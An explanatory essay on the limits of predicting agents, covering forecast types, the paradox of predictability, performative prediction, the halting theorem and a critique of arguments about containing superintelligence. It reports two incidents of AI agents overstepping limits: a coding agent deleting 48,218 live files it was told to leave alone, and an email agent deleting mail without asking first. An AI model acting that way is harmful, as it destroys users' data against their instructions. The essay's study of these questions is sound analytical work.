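# Can a Machine Predict How Another Agent Will React in Every Situation?

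## What it would take to predict an agent in every situation

Drivers predict what others will do at crossroads, chess players do so at the board, and companies do so before giving a task to a new employee or an AI system. But no predictor, human or machine, can do this for every agent in every situation, and mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have found several separate reasons why. A good predictor can still foresee much of what many agents do in many situations. People deciding whether to trust an agent usually need to predict only a few things about it, such as whether it will leave their files alone.

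An agent is anything that responds to a situation with an action, such as a person, an animal, or an AI system. Its policy is the rule that determines its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every possible situation. A predictor is a person or machine that states what an agent will do before the agent does it.

For an agent with a memory, the situation includes the past. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) starts from a formal model in which each action is a function of all the agent's past actions, observations and rewards. A colleague who lost an important document last week is therefore in a new situation when asked to delete something today, even if the request is worded as usual. For a language model, an AI system that continues a text, the situation is all the text so far, including earlier instructions.

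Predicting an agent in every situation means knowing its whole policy. The impossibility results mostly concern a more ambitious goal, a single predictor that works for all agents. They show that every candidate predictor fails on some agent in some situation. It does not follow that any particular agent is unpredictable, and many mistakes about the predictability of AI come from making that inference.

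### Four kinds of prediction

Suppose a manager asks an assistant, who may be a colleague or an AI program, to delete an old draft from a shared folder.

An exact prediction specifies a particular action, such as that the assistant will delete the draft at once without asking anything. When people call someone predictable, they usually mean that this kind of prediction is possible. Any randomness in the agent can make it wrong.

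A probabilistic prediction gives the odds, say a 70% chance that the assistant deletes the draft at once and a 30% chance that it first asks which version the manager means. Suppose nobody can improve on those odds, because the assistant is a language model that picks its words partly by chance. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field for forecasting AI systems' success and safety, calculates how such randomness limits forecasts of a biased coin. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so a perfect forecaster scores 0. A forecaster who states the true 70% scores 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21, and no other fixed forecast does better. Even with complete knowledge of the policy, a predictor that always names the likelier action is wrong about three times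 in ten.

A property prediction states that all of an agent's actions will satisfy some condition, for instance that the assistant never deletes a file nobody asked it to delete. Such a prediction can be easy even when exact prediction is hopeless. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives a numerical example in which you start with 0.5, square it, subtract 1.9, and repeat. An error of one ten-billionth in the starting value ruins any forecast of the exact number after about 44 steps. But the number always stays between −2 and 2, because any number between −1.9 and 1.9 has a square between 0 and 3.61, and subtracting 1.9 gives a number between −1.9 and 1.71, which is within the original range.

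A property prediction uses the word "never", so it has to hold in every situation. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a 2026 case in which a developer told an AI coding agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved a test environment with 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to another location on the disk. While clearing out the environment, the agent followed them into the developer's live files and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. The prediction "it will leave the originals alone" was therefore false, even though it had held for ten jobs.

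Finally, an outcome prediction states the result without the actions that lead to it, such as that the draft will be gone by this evening. In Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but confidently expects to arrive, because the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, knows the roads and plans well enough to get there, and the visitor knows this. Similarly, a weak chess player can expect the former world champion Garry Kasparov to beat a lesser grandmaster without being able to guess any of the moves.

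One reader objected in a comment on the essay that this is not strange. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, but when the heating comes on depends on the weather and on who is in the room. The objection seems right, and it makes outcome prediction more useful, because the method then applies to any system that keeps correcting its course towards a known goal. The method fails when the predictor is wrong about the goal or overestimates the agent's ability to reach it.

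It also doesn't show which route the agent will take. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter-than-human system. They may still foresee the overall outcome, he writes, but most paths to a desirable state are unsafe or have bad side effects. For example, an assistant could get rid of the draft by wiping the entire shared folder.

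So the manager needs both an outcome prediction, that the draft will go, and a property prediction, that nothing else will. The exact commands hardly matter. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes much the same recommendation for systems that people use because the output is new to them. Forecasting every word of a marketing speech would defeat the purpose of asking for one, but the client may well want to know in advance whether it will be offensive.

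### How many situations there are

Language models read text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^5) tokens, there are (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, perhaps a page and a half of English. A billion computers, each testing a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, would have tested fewer than 10^36 of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, 10^1000 prompts would remain. People now give AI agents far longer texts, along with files and tools.

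No list of tests covers a noticeable fraction of such a space. Anyone who predicts an agent from its record is relying on the agent to treat similar situations in similar ways.

Suppose an agent can face n possible situations, and in each it either deletes a file or does not. It could then follow any of 2^n policies. A tester who has watched the agent in k situations can rule out every policy that disagrees with the record, which leaves 2^(n−k). In any situation the tester has not watched, the agent deletes the file under exactly half of the remaining policies. If all policies were equally likely to begin with, the probability of deletion there would still be 50% after a million faultless tests.

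This is a simple relative of the "no free lunch" theorems, which *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists among the limits on induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Averaged evenly over all possible problems, every method of learning from examples performs equally well. The survey also notes that methods do differ once the problems have some structure. Real agents have plenty of structure, since colleagues have habits and training tends to give an AI system similar responses to similar inputs.

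The hard part is knowing which situations are similar. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an AI agent access to her email. Goldman (2026) reported that the agent had worked well for weeks in a small test inbox, but in the real one it began deleting her mail although she had told it to ask first. Yue's explanation, which Willison reproduced on his weblog, was that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, a step in which the software condenses earlier text to save space, and that her instruction was lost in the process. The task seemed the same to Yue in both inboxes, but the difference in size mattered to how the agent behaved, and none of the tests had varied it.

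Still, the number of situations does not by itself determine whether an agent can be predicted. Suppose a clean-up program deletes any file whose name ends in ".tmp" and leaves the rest. The possible file names are endless, but anyone who has read the rule can predict what the program will do with each of them. A huge number of situations makes it impractical to try them one by one, but a predictor who knows the rule, or the relevant part of it, does not need to. Conversely, if an agent faces only one situation but decides by tossing a fair coin, exact predictions will be wrong half the time.

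What matters is how well the available predictors can capture the pattern. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One measurement, how winding the road is, suffices to forecast where system A will do well. For system B the measurement is fog. Systems C and D require both, and for E and F no simple formula in those two quantities works at all. The paper accordingly defines unpredictability relative to a family of predictors F with a limited budget b of data, computing power and so on:

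Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is a predictor's stated probabilities, v is what happens, S is a penalty such as the Brier score, and E averages over the situations that arise. Q is the lowest average penalty a predictor can achieve with the available resources. The same framework also allows a more modest aim than prediction in every situation, which is to find what the paper calls the validity envelope. This is the largest range of conditions in which the system performs well enough and forecasts of its performance are accurate enough. For example, a passenger who knows that system A is reliable on straight roads can use it there and drive the mountain pass themselves.

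### Laplace's intelligence and predictors inside the world

The hope of complete prediction comes from determinism, an old idea about nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, determinism holds if the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Its best-known expression is in Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), the English translation of a book he developed from a 1795 lecture. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and can analyse these data. For this intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". He included people, because he thought even the freest will needs a motive that determines it.

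Laplace took astronomy as his model. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one object and correctly predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows its path just as strictly as a planet, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. He held that probability measures that ignorance against what we do know. If one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two only white ones, the chance of drawing black from C is one third. The contents of the urns stay the same, but the chance rises to one half for someone who learns that A is white, and to certainty for someone who also learns that B is white.

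Knowing more could remove some of the chance in AI systems. A language model's random choices usually come from numbers that a computer generates by a fixed rule, so a predictor who knew the starting number could in principle work them out. Many physicists think quantum events involve chance that no further knowledge would remove. Ordinary users make a similar distinction. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), which draws on interviews about AI systems, separates an epistemic side of predictability, which concerns knowledge, from an aleatory side, which concerns chance. One participant expected a system to become increasingly predictable with experience, which fits the epistemic side.

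Laplace conceded that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he imagined. A predictor's position matters as well as its intelligence. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) distinguishes an outside predictor, which is not part of the universe and knows its laws and initial state perfectly, from an embedded predictor, which is part of the same world as the agent it predicts. Determinism guarantees success only for the outside predictor. Every real forecaster is embedded and therefore faces limits that more intelligence does not by itself remove.

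One requirement is access to the facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary notices a bright blue star one night and decides to stay outdoors a little longer. A month earlier, the light that would catch her eye was still far outside the solar system. To calculate her decision a month ahead from the laws of physics, a predictor would need to know the physical state of everything within one light-month of Earth, but no signal from the edge of that region could reach Earth before the starlight did. An astronomer might still bet that the star would keep shining, but would be relying on a known regularity rather than calculating the outcome from a complete physical state, as Laplace imagined.

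A predictor's size also limits what it can predict. Demski and Garrabrant contrast a player who can hold an entire video game in mind with an agent who lives inside the world she is trying to understand. The agent is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of all of it. Prediction is even harder when the world contains agents like the predictor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every environment a computer could simulate, but that no computer could run. If its environment contains a second AIXI, no computer could simulate that environment, so it is not among those the first AIXI considers.

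An embedded predictor's forecast is itself a physical event, so it may influence what it predicts. Often the influence is negligible. Rummens and Cuypers point out that an astronomer calculating Jupiter's orbit can safely ignore the gravitational pull of the calculation. The influence can be larger when people hear a forecast of their own behaviour, because they may change what they do in response.

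### Limits of principle, and limits of data, time or skill

When a prediction fails, it is usually because the predictor measured too coarsely, ran out of time or did not understand the agent. Better instruments, faster computers or more study would have helped. A limit of principle holds for every predictor of a stated kind, however well equipped. Rummens and Cuypers describe one such limit. They grant an embedded predictor unlimited storage, perfectly precise measurements and arbitrarily exact calculations, all in a finite time. It still fails if it must reveal its forecast to a counterpredictive agent, one that does the opposite of any prediction it learns of. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly in all cases. Undecidability sets a limit of principle for predictors that are themselves programs.

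Such a limit applies only under its stated conditions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that one particular deterministic system has zero unpredictability once the family of predictors includes all computable functions, because one of those functions predicts it perfectly. The remaining limit is resources, since finding that function may take an infeasible amount of computation.

The incidents involving Yue's inbox and the 48,218 deleted files were both predictable in principle. Someone could have foreseen the first by trying the email agent on a very large inbox, and the second by knowing how the coding agent treated junctions.

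## Predictions that reach the agent they are about

Yue's email agent and the coding agent would have done the same damage if someone had predicted it without telling them. Rummens and Cuypers's counterpredictive agent, by contrast, learns what it is predicted to do and then does something else. Philosophers call the resulting problem the paradox of predictability.

### A forecast that defeats itself

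Suppose a voter in a referendum will choose between 0 and 1. At a fixed time before the vote, a predictor has to write down one of these numbers. Call the written number P and the voter's action A. The predictor succeeds if

P = A

Now add two conditions. The voter sees P before voting, which Rummens and Cuypers call the revelation condition. The voter is also counterpredictive:

A = not-P

Together the two equations require

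P = not-P

and neither number satisfies this. If the predictor writes 0, the voter chooses 1, and if the predictor writes 1, the voter chooses 0.

An agent can falsify a prediction it receives about itself without having free will, or even a mind. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red and a green light. Someone types in a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. A beginner could write the program, and it would run on an ordinary deterministic computer.

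The box is otherwise very easy to predict. A bystander who sees someone type "green" knows that the red light will come on. The rule "it always flashes the colour that nobody typed" describes its whole policy and is never wrong. The paradox rules out only an exact prediction of the next flash that is typed into the box before it flashes.

The argument therefore doesn't apply to a secret prediction. Rummens (2022) points out in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that a predictor can work out the right answer and store it in memory, but cannot then reveal it without making it false. The prediction may not stay secret, though, because the predictor may give it away by acting on it, or a clever agent may work it out unaided.

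The philosopher Michael Scriven used that last possibility in 1965, in the paper that made the paradox well known. His agent never sees the forecast, but it has the same information and abilities as the predictor, so it repeats the calculation and does the opposite of what it predicts. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Karl Popper had argued in 1950 that a predictor inside a deterministic world could not fully foresee its own future. Donald MacKay had claimed from 1960 that a choice stays logically open until the person makes it, even if physics determines it. David Lewis and J. S. Richardson answered Scriven in 1966, and the debate continued into the 1970s, then faded until Rummens and Cuypers helped to revive it.

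### Why the predictor fails

Rummens and Cuypers attribute an early explanation, based on speed, to Lewis and Richardson among others. Suppose the predictor writes 0, realises that the voter will now choose 1, and secretly notes down 1. If the voter discovers the note, the voter switches to 0, the predictor makes another note, and so on until the polls close. The faster calculator seems to win. But the original task required a forecast early enough for the voter to react, and a predictor who waits until the voter has no time to do so is hardly making a prediction.

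The predictor can fail even with all the relevant knowledge, though others blamed the failure on missing knowledge. Suppose everyone knows that a predictor who cannot find a correct answer will write 0 by default. Then everyone, including the predictor, also knows that the voter will choose 1. The predictor still cannot write 1, because the voter would then choose 0.

Rummens and Cuypers instead trace the failure to the fact that the forecast is itself a physical event. Let U₀ be the state of a deterministic world at the start. The laws of nature then fix both the forecast and the action:

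P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀)

Here the functions g and h describe how the laws lead from the starting state to each event. These two equations already determine P and A. Requiring that P = A adds a third equation, which may not be consistent with the first two. But an outside predictor's forecast can always equal A, because that forecast is not an event in the world.

If the forecast influences the action, the action becomes a function of the forecast, A = f(P), and a correct forecast has to satisfy P = f(P). With two possible actions, 0 and 1, an agent can react to a forecast in four ways: follow it, reverse it, always choose 0, or always choose 1. Only reversal leaves no correct forecast. With n possible actions there are nⁿ reaction rules, and (n − 1)ⁿ of them make every forecast false, which is 25% of the rules for two actions and about 37% when n is large. Rummens and Cuypers think that such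 equations generally have no solution, which seems too pessimistic.

People defy only some of the forecasts they hear. Rummens and Cuypers describe agents who defy a forecast only under certain conditions, such as when they find out that the predictor wants to manipulate them. Someone who is told "you will help your neighbour fix the shed tomorrow" will probably help if they see no reason not to.

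Ismael adds an argument about what a predictor inside the world can know. To derive a future event from the laws of physics, a predictor needs the total state of the world, including the fact that nothing else exists. In Newton's physics, any list of past events is compatible with some further object whose pull would change the outcome, so the predictor can never establish that its list is complete, however many facts it collects. In relativity, the obstacle is the delay described in the example of Mary's star. Nobody inside the world could therefore be Laplace's intelligence, so no such intelligence will ever encounter the light box.

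Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that the predictor could collect every fact about some past moment and guess that there are no more. If the guess is correct, and the predictor also has the right laws and calculates correctly, its forecast ought to come true, but the box will still falsify it. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, likewise argue that the paradox can be resolved without ruling out all-knowing predictors. The light box can also be understood from its wiring diagram, without knowing the state of the universe, and a predictor who has the diagram still fails.

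Dorst's own explanation relies on Humeanism, the view, named after the philosopher David Hume, that the laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens. That includes the box's next flash, so a predictor whose forecast the box is about to falsify cannot have had the right summary. Dorst accepts that this explanation works only if the future does not exist yet, which looks incompatible with some of our best physical theories.

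That is a lot to accept, and another part of Ismael's paper suggests an explanation that assumes less. The announcement is one of the causes of the flash, so to calculate the flash, the predictor must first know what it will announce, which is what it is trying to calculate. For the light box, no announcement is consistent with its own effects, so no correct calculation can end in one. This is true whether the laws are summaries or something more, and it fits Rummens and Cuypers's account of the forecast as a physical event.

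Victor Gijsbers proposed in 2021 that every version of the paradox arises from undecidability. The paradox does resemble Alan Turing's proof about programs that halt, which uses the same reversal. But Rummens replies that some versions are decidable. In the case of the predictor who writes 0 by default, for example, anyone can work out both the forecast and the vote. Rummens accepts Gijsbers's example as technically correct, but finds its conditions too artificial to tell us much about how people deal with each other.

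### What follows for determinism

*One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2024) uses the paradox to refute "scientific determinism", a picture of the world in which free will could not exist. But *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syropoulos) argues that the paradox has nothing to do with determinism or free will.

Dzhafarov (2023) disagreed with Syropoulos in a one-page review. Dzhafarov imagines an all-knowing demon that tries to predict whether it will move or stay put in exactly one hour. Whatever it predicts, it can do the opposite. This resembles the liar paradox, the puzzle of the sentence "this sentence is false". But the liar's sentence has no truth value, whereas the demon will either move or stay in an hour. Dzhafarov concludes that either determinism somehow prevents the demon from defying its own prediction, or a deterministic world can contain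 things that the demon cannot predict.

The light box supports the second option, because it is deterministic and predictions about it still fail. The paradox therefore refutes the inference from "the past fixes everything" to "someone inside the world could predict everything", but it cannot refute determinism, and Syropoulos is right on that point. We also can't learn much about free will from it. Rummens and Cuypers note that a machine without a soul can be counterpredictive, and that a person who does exactly what others expected may still have acted freely.

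### Public forecasts that come true

Economists worried about the same problem before philosophers did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what businesses and customers did. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a modern example in which a traffic service forecasts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and it fills up. Other forecasts make themselves more likely to come true. A video platform that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

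An answer to Morgenstern came in 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, asked under what conditions a published forecast could change what people do and still come true. If p is the published forecast and R(p) is the outcome that follows it, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast comes true when p = R(p), which means p is a fixed point of R. This equation has the same form as Rummens and Cuypers's P = f(P), except that the forecast can also take values between 0 and 1.

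The three economists showed that a fixed point always exists if R is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never cause sudden jumps in the outcome. The gap R(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0, because no outcome is below 0, and it cannot be positive at p = 1, because no outcome is above 1. Since the gap changes continuously, it must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is right. The same result holds for several quantities at once, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

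Suppose a traffic service publishes the share p of drivers that it expects to take a certain road, and the share who then take it is

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If the forecast is 0, 90% of drivers choose the road, hoping to have it to themselves. If the forecast is 1, only 30% do. A correct forecast p has to satisfy p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5625, so 56.25% of drivers take the road when the service publishes that figure.

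The service could find this number without knowing the formula by publishing a guess, counting the cars and publishing the count as its next forecast. Starting from 0.9, it would publish 0.36, then 0.684, 0.490, 0.606, 0.536 and so on. The forecasts alternate between too high and too low, but each error is 0.6 times the size of the previous one. After ten corrections, the forecast is within about 0.2 percentage points of the fixed point.

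Correction can fail even when a fixed point exists. If drivers reacted more strongly, with R(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 0.5 would come true. But a service that started with a forecast of 0.9 would observe 0.1, publish that, observe 0.9, and alternate between the two forever.

Now suppose that every driver takes the road when the forecast is below 0.5, and none does when it is 0.5 or higher. A forecast below 0.5 produces an outcome of 1, and any other forecast produces 0. As with the light box, no forecast is correct, because R jumps from above p to below it without ever equalling p.

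Large groups are usually easier to predict than single agents when they hear the prediction, since drivers, for example, differ in how much traffic they will put up with and rarely all switch at the same point. The 1954 argument can also apply to one agent if its probabilities change gradually. Suppose an assistant is told "the probability that you will delete the draft is p" and then deletes it with probability 1 − p. The forecast p = 0.5 is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant will delete the draft.

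### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. When the bank later trains a new model on its records, those records partly reflect the old model's ratings.

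Let θ be the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) the data that people generate once the model is in use. The usual response to changing data is to retrain, which means finding the model that best fits D(θ), putting it into use, collecting new data and repeating. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) produces the same model, which makes it a fixed point of retraining, as 0.5625 was for the traffic service.

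They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most ε × d. The difference between two sets of data is measured by the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance the data points must move to turn one set into the other. The other two symbols describe the loss, the penalty that training is meant to minimise. Its smoothness β limits how much a change in a data point can alter the loss's slope, which is used in training to decide which way to adjust the model. Its strong convexity γ is the loss's least curvature, so a large γ means that the penalty rises steeply on either side of the best model.

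The proof starts with two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes differ by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, this difference can move the best model by at most βεd/γ. After one round of retraining, the two models are therefore at most βε/γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero with repeated retraining.

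In the road example with squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 2, so γ/β = 1. The sensitivity of 0.6 satisfies the condition, and each retraining multiplied the service's error by εβ/γ = 0.6. The drivers with R(p) = 1 − p have a sensitivity of exactly 1, and retraining on them went back and forth forever. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed examples in which retraining fails when any one of the assumptions about ε, β and γ does not hold. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, still gives the same condition for the basic method.

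A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends partly on a visible feature and partly on the forecast. If both effects are set to 0.2, the stable model forecasts heads with 75% probability when the feature is present, and heads then comes up 75% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.1875. A model that forecasts 83% makes heads come up about 77% of the time, so its forecast is too high. But its average squared error is only 0.183, because it has made the coin more lopsided and so easier to forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of gaining accuracy steering, as opposed to learning. Rewarding a forecaster only for accuracy therefore also rewards some manipulation.

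The main weakness of the 2020 theorem is that real reactions often jump. Doctors may treat every patient above some threshold of predicted risk and nobody below it, so a tiny change in the prediction can greatly change a patient's outcome. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), researchers have found that a stable model may not exist when reactions jump. When reactions are continuous but strong, one exists, but finding it can be "PPAD-hard", which means at least as hard as a large class of problems that have guaranteed solutions but no known fast method for finding them.

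The solution is to choose among several models at random. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) connects stability with "no-regret" learning methods, whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A random pick from all the models such a method has used is stable on average, whatever the reactions. In the example of the drivers who all switch at 0.5, suppose the service tosses a coin each morning and publishes either 0.49 or 0.51. The road fills when the forecast is 0.49 and empties when it is 0.51. Over many days, the average forecast and average outcome are both 0.5, and no single fixed forecast would have fitted the resulting data much better.

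Such methods can require a company to release many models, which is often the expensive part. A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo reduced the number of releases to roughly d × log(1/δ), where d is now the number of adjustable parameters and δ is the acceptable error. Cutting δ from 1% to 0.01% about doubles the number of releases, whereas with the earlier method the number grew as a power of 1/δ. They also proved that in the worst case, when high accuracy is required, no method can do much better.

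Several companies may also retrain models that affect one another's data. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) extends the convergence result to this case, using a table Γ of the models' influences on themselves and one another. All the models settle into one joint equilibrium if the spectral radius of Γ, the factor by which these influences can amplify a disturbance in each round, is below 1. For example, two services that each have an influence of 0.6 on their own next forecast would both converge alone. If each also has an influence of 0.5 on the other's forecast, the spectral radius is 1.1 and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

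Stability and correctness on average are modest achievements. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find calibrated public forecasts, even if people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, the event happens in about 70% of the cases given a 70% chance. Perdomo's method also works within many subgroups at once, and needs about as much data as forecasting something that does not react. But the forecasts may carry no information. The service that publishes 0.49 or 0.51 passes any calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, yet its forecasts are off by about 0.5 every day.

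Perdomo also proved that a calibrated forecast can be the least accurate one available. Suppose an event always happens with the probability the forecaster announces. Every forecast is then calibrated, but a forecast of 50% has the largest average squared error, 0.25, while a forecast of 100% would come true every time.

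## Why no program can predict every program

Scriven's agent defied a secret prediction by repeating the predictor's calculation. A computer program can do the same if it contains a copy of the predictor, so no program can predict every program.

### The halting theorem

Some programs eventually stop, or halt, and others run forever. Suppose someone offers a halting checker, a program that takes any program p and any input x and always determines, in a finite time, whether p halts on x. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that no such checker can exist. Anyone who had one could use it to write a program q, which takes the text of a program p as its input and follows two steps:

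1. Use the checker to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
2. If the answer is "it halts", loop forever. If the answer is "it runs forever", halt.

The program q can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code. If the checker predicts that q halts on this input, q loops forever, and if it predicts that q runs forever, q halts. The checker is wrong about q in either case, so it is not perfect.

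If a program halts, you can find that out by running it and waiting. But if it is still running after a year, you can't tell from that whether it will ever stop.

The theorem is usually named after Alan Turing, whose 1936 paper introduced what we now call Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite set of rules and unlimited memory. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper doesn't mention halting, and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a given symbol, which is closer to what an agent's owner wants to know than whether the program halts.

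### From halting to other behaviour

Suppose a message checker could determine, for every program, whether it will ever send the message "delete everything". Take any program p and input x, and write a new program:

1. Run p on x in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that lets no messages out.
2. Then send "delete everything".

The new program sends the message if p halts on x, and otherwise never gets to step 2. (Without the sandbox, p might send the message itself.) We could therefore use the message checker to find out whether p halts on x. Since this works for every p and x, a perfect message checker would give us a perfect halting checker, which cannot exist.

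In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the same holds for every property of programs that meets two conditions. The property must depend only on what a program outputs for each input, if it outputs anything, and some programs must have the property while others lack it. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has such a property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives a short proof that no program can check every program for a behavioral property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and choose a program g that has it. To test whether a program p halts on input x, build a new program that, for any input y, runs p on x and then g on y. If p halts on x, the new program behaves exactly like g and has the property.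 If p runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and lacks the property. A perfect checker for the property could therefore determine whether any program halts on any input, which no program can do. If the silent program has the property, as with "never sends this message", the proof uses a g that lacks it.

### What the theorems leave possible

The theorems rule out a single program that gives the right answer, in a finite time, about every program. Every checker therefore fails on some program, either by giving a wrong answer or by never answering. But no single program makes every checker fail. For a particular program and input, the right answer is either yes or no, so either a checker that always outputs yes or one that always outputs no will be right, though this doesn't tell us which. Undecidability therefore applies only to infinite collections of questions.

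Many programs are also easy to understand. Here is one that accepts any whole number n from 0 upwards:

1. If n is 0, send "done" and halt.
2. Otherwise, send "working", subtract 1 from n and go back to step 1.

Each round lowers n by 1, so n reaches 0 after exactly n rounds. For every input, the program sends "working" n times and "done" once, then halts. It never sends "delete everything", because it contains no instruction to do so. These three sentences prove an exact prediction for infinitely many situations.

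Other short programs are much harder to predict. Hamkins and Nenu describe one that searches for ever larger twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) and prints a digit for each pair it finds. To know whether it will print forever, you would have to know whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which number theorists have been trying to find out for well over a century.

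Checkers become much more useful if they may give up. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes programs called deciders, which output "halt", "nonhalt" or "unknown" and each specialise in one kind of endless behaviour. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) used other deciders to settle whether each of 181,385,789 Turing machines with five internal states halts when it starts with a blank memory. Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result. The slowest machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps, so a five-state machine that runs for longer will never stop. In 2021, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unsettled. Simply running the machines is hopeless with six states, because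 one that Pavel Kropitz found in 2010 takes more than 10^36,534 steps to halt.

No set of axioms that proves only true statements can prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. If one could, a computer could run any program while searching through all possible proofs. Either the program would halt or the search would find a proof that it never does. The computer could then decide halting for every program, which is impossible. Stronger axioms may settle a program that weaker ones miss, but they will miss others.

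Some authors draw conclusions that the theorems don't support. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) infer from Turing's theorem and Kurt Gödel's related work on the limits of proof that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. But a computer that could run any program can still behave predictably, for example by running only the countdown above. In *Uncomputability and free will*, Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) take any program meant to predict agents' choices and construct an agent that does the opposite of what it predicts. They then identify free will with behaviour that no program can compute, and conclude that AI cannot simulate it. But if the predictor always finishes its calculation, this agent is itself an ordinary program, which any computer could run.

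### What the theorems mean for AI

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting theorem to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. Their proof uses a program that runs another program, p, on an input x and then harms people, so it reaches the harmful step only if p halts. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They conclude that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will be contained.

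The argument assumes a superintelligence that can simulate any Turing machine and may receive any input. This assumption allows a single agent's behavior to be undecidable. If an agent runs whatever program it receives, predicting it in every situation means predicting every program, which no program can do. But this result depends on the agent running any program for any length of time. If its owner cut off every program after a million steps, a predictor could find out what the agent does with any given input by running a copy of the agent.

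The conclusion Alfonseca and colleagues reach also depends on how they define containment. Their controller must stop the AI when it would do harm and let it act when it would not. A controller that blocks everything prevents all harm, and a less extreme one could block whatever it cannot prove harmless. They say that some error rate will always remain, but the errors could all be false alarms. They discuss formal verification, which means proving that software meets a specification, but consider it too restrictive for the problems people would want a superintelligence to solve. That may be true, but it is an engineering judgement and does not follow from the halting theorem.

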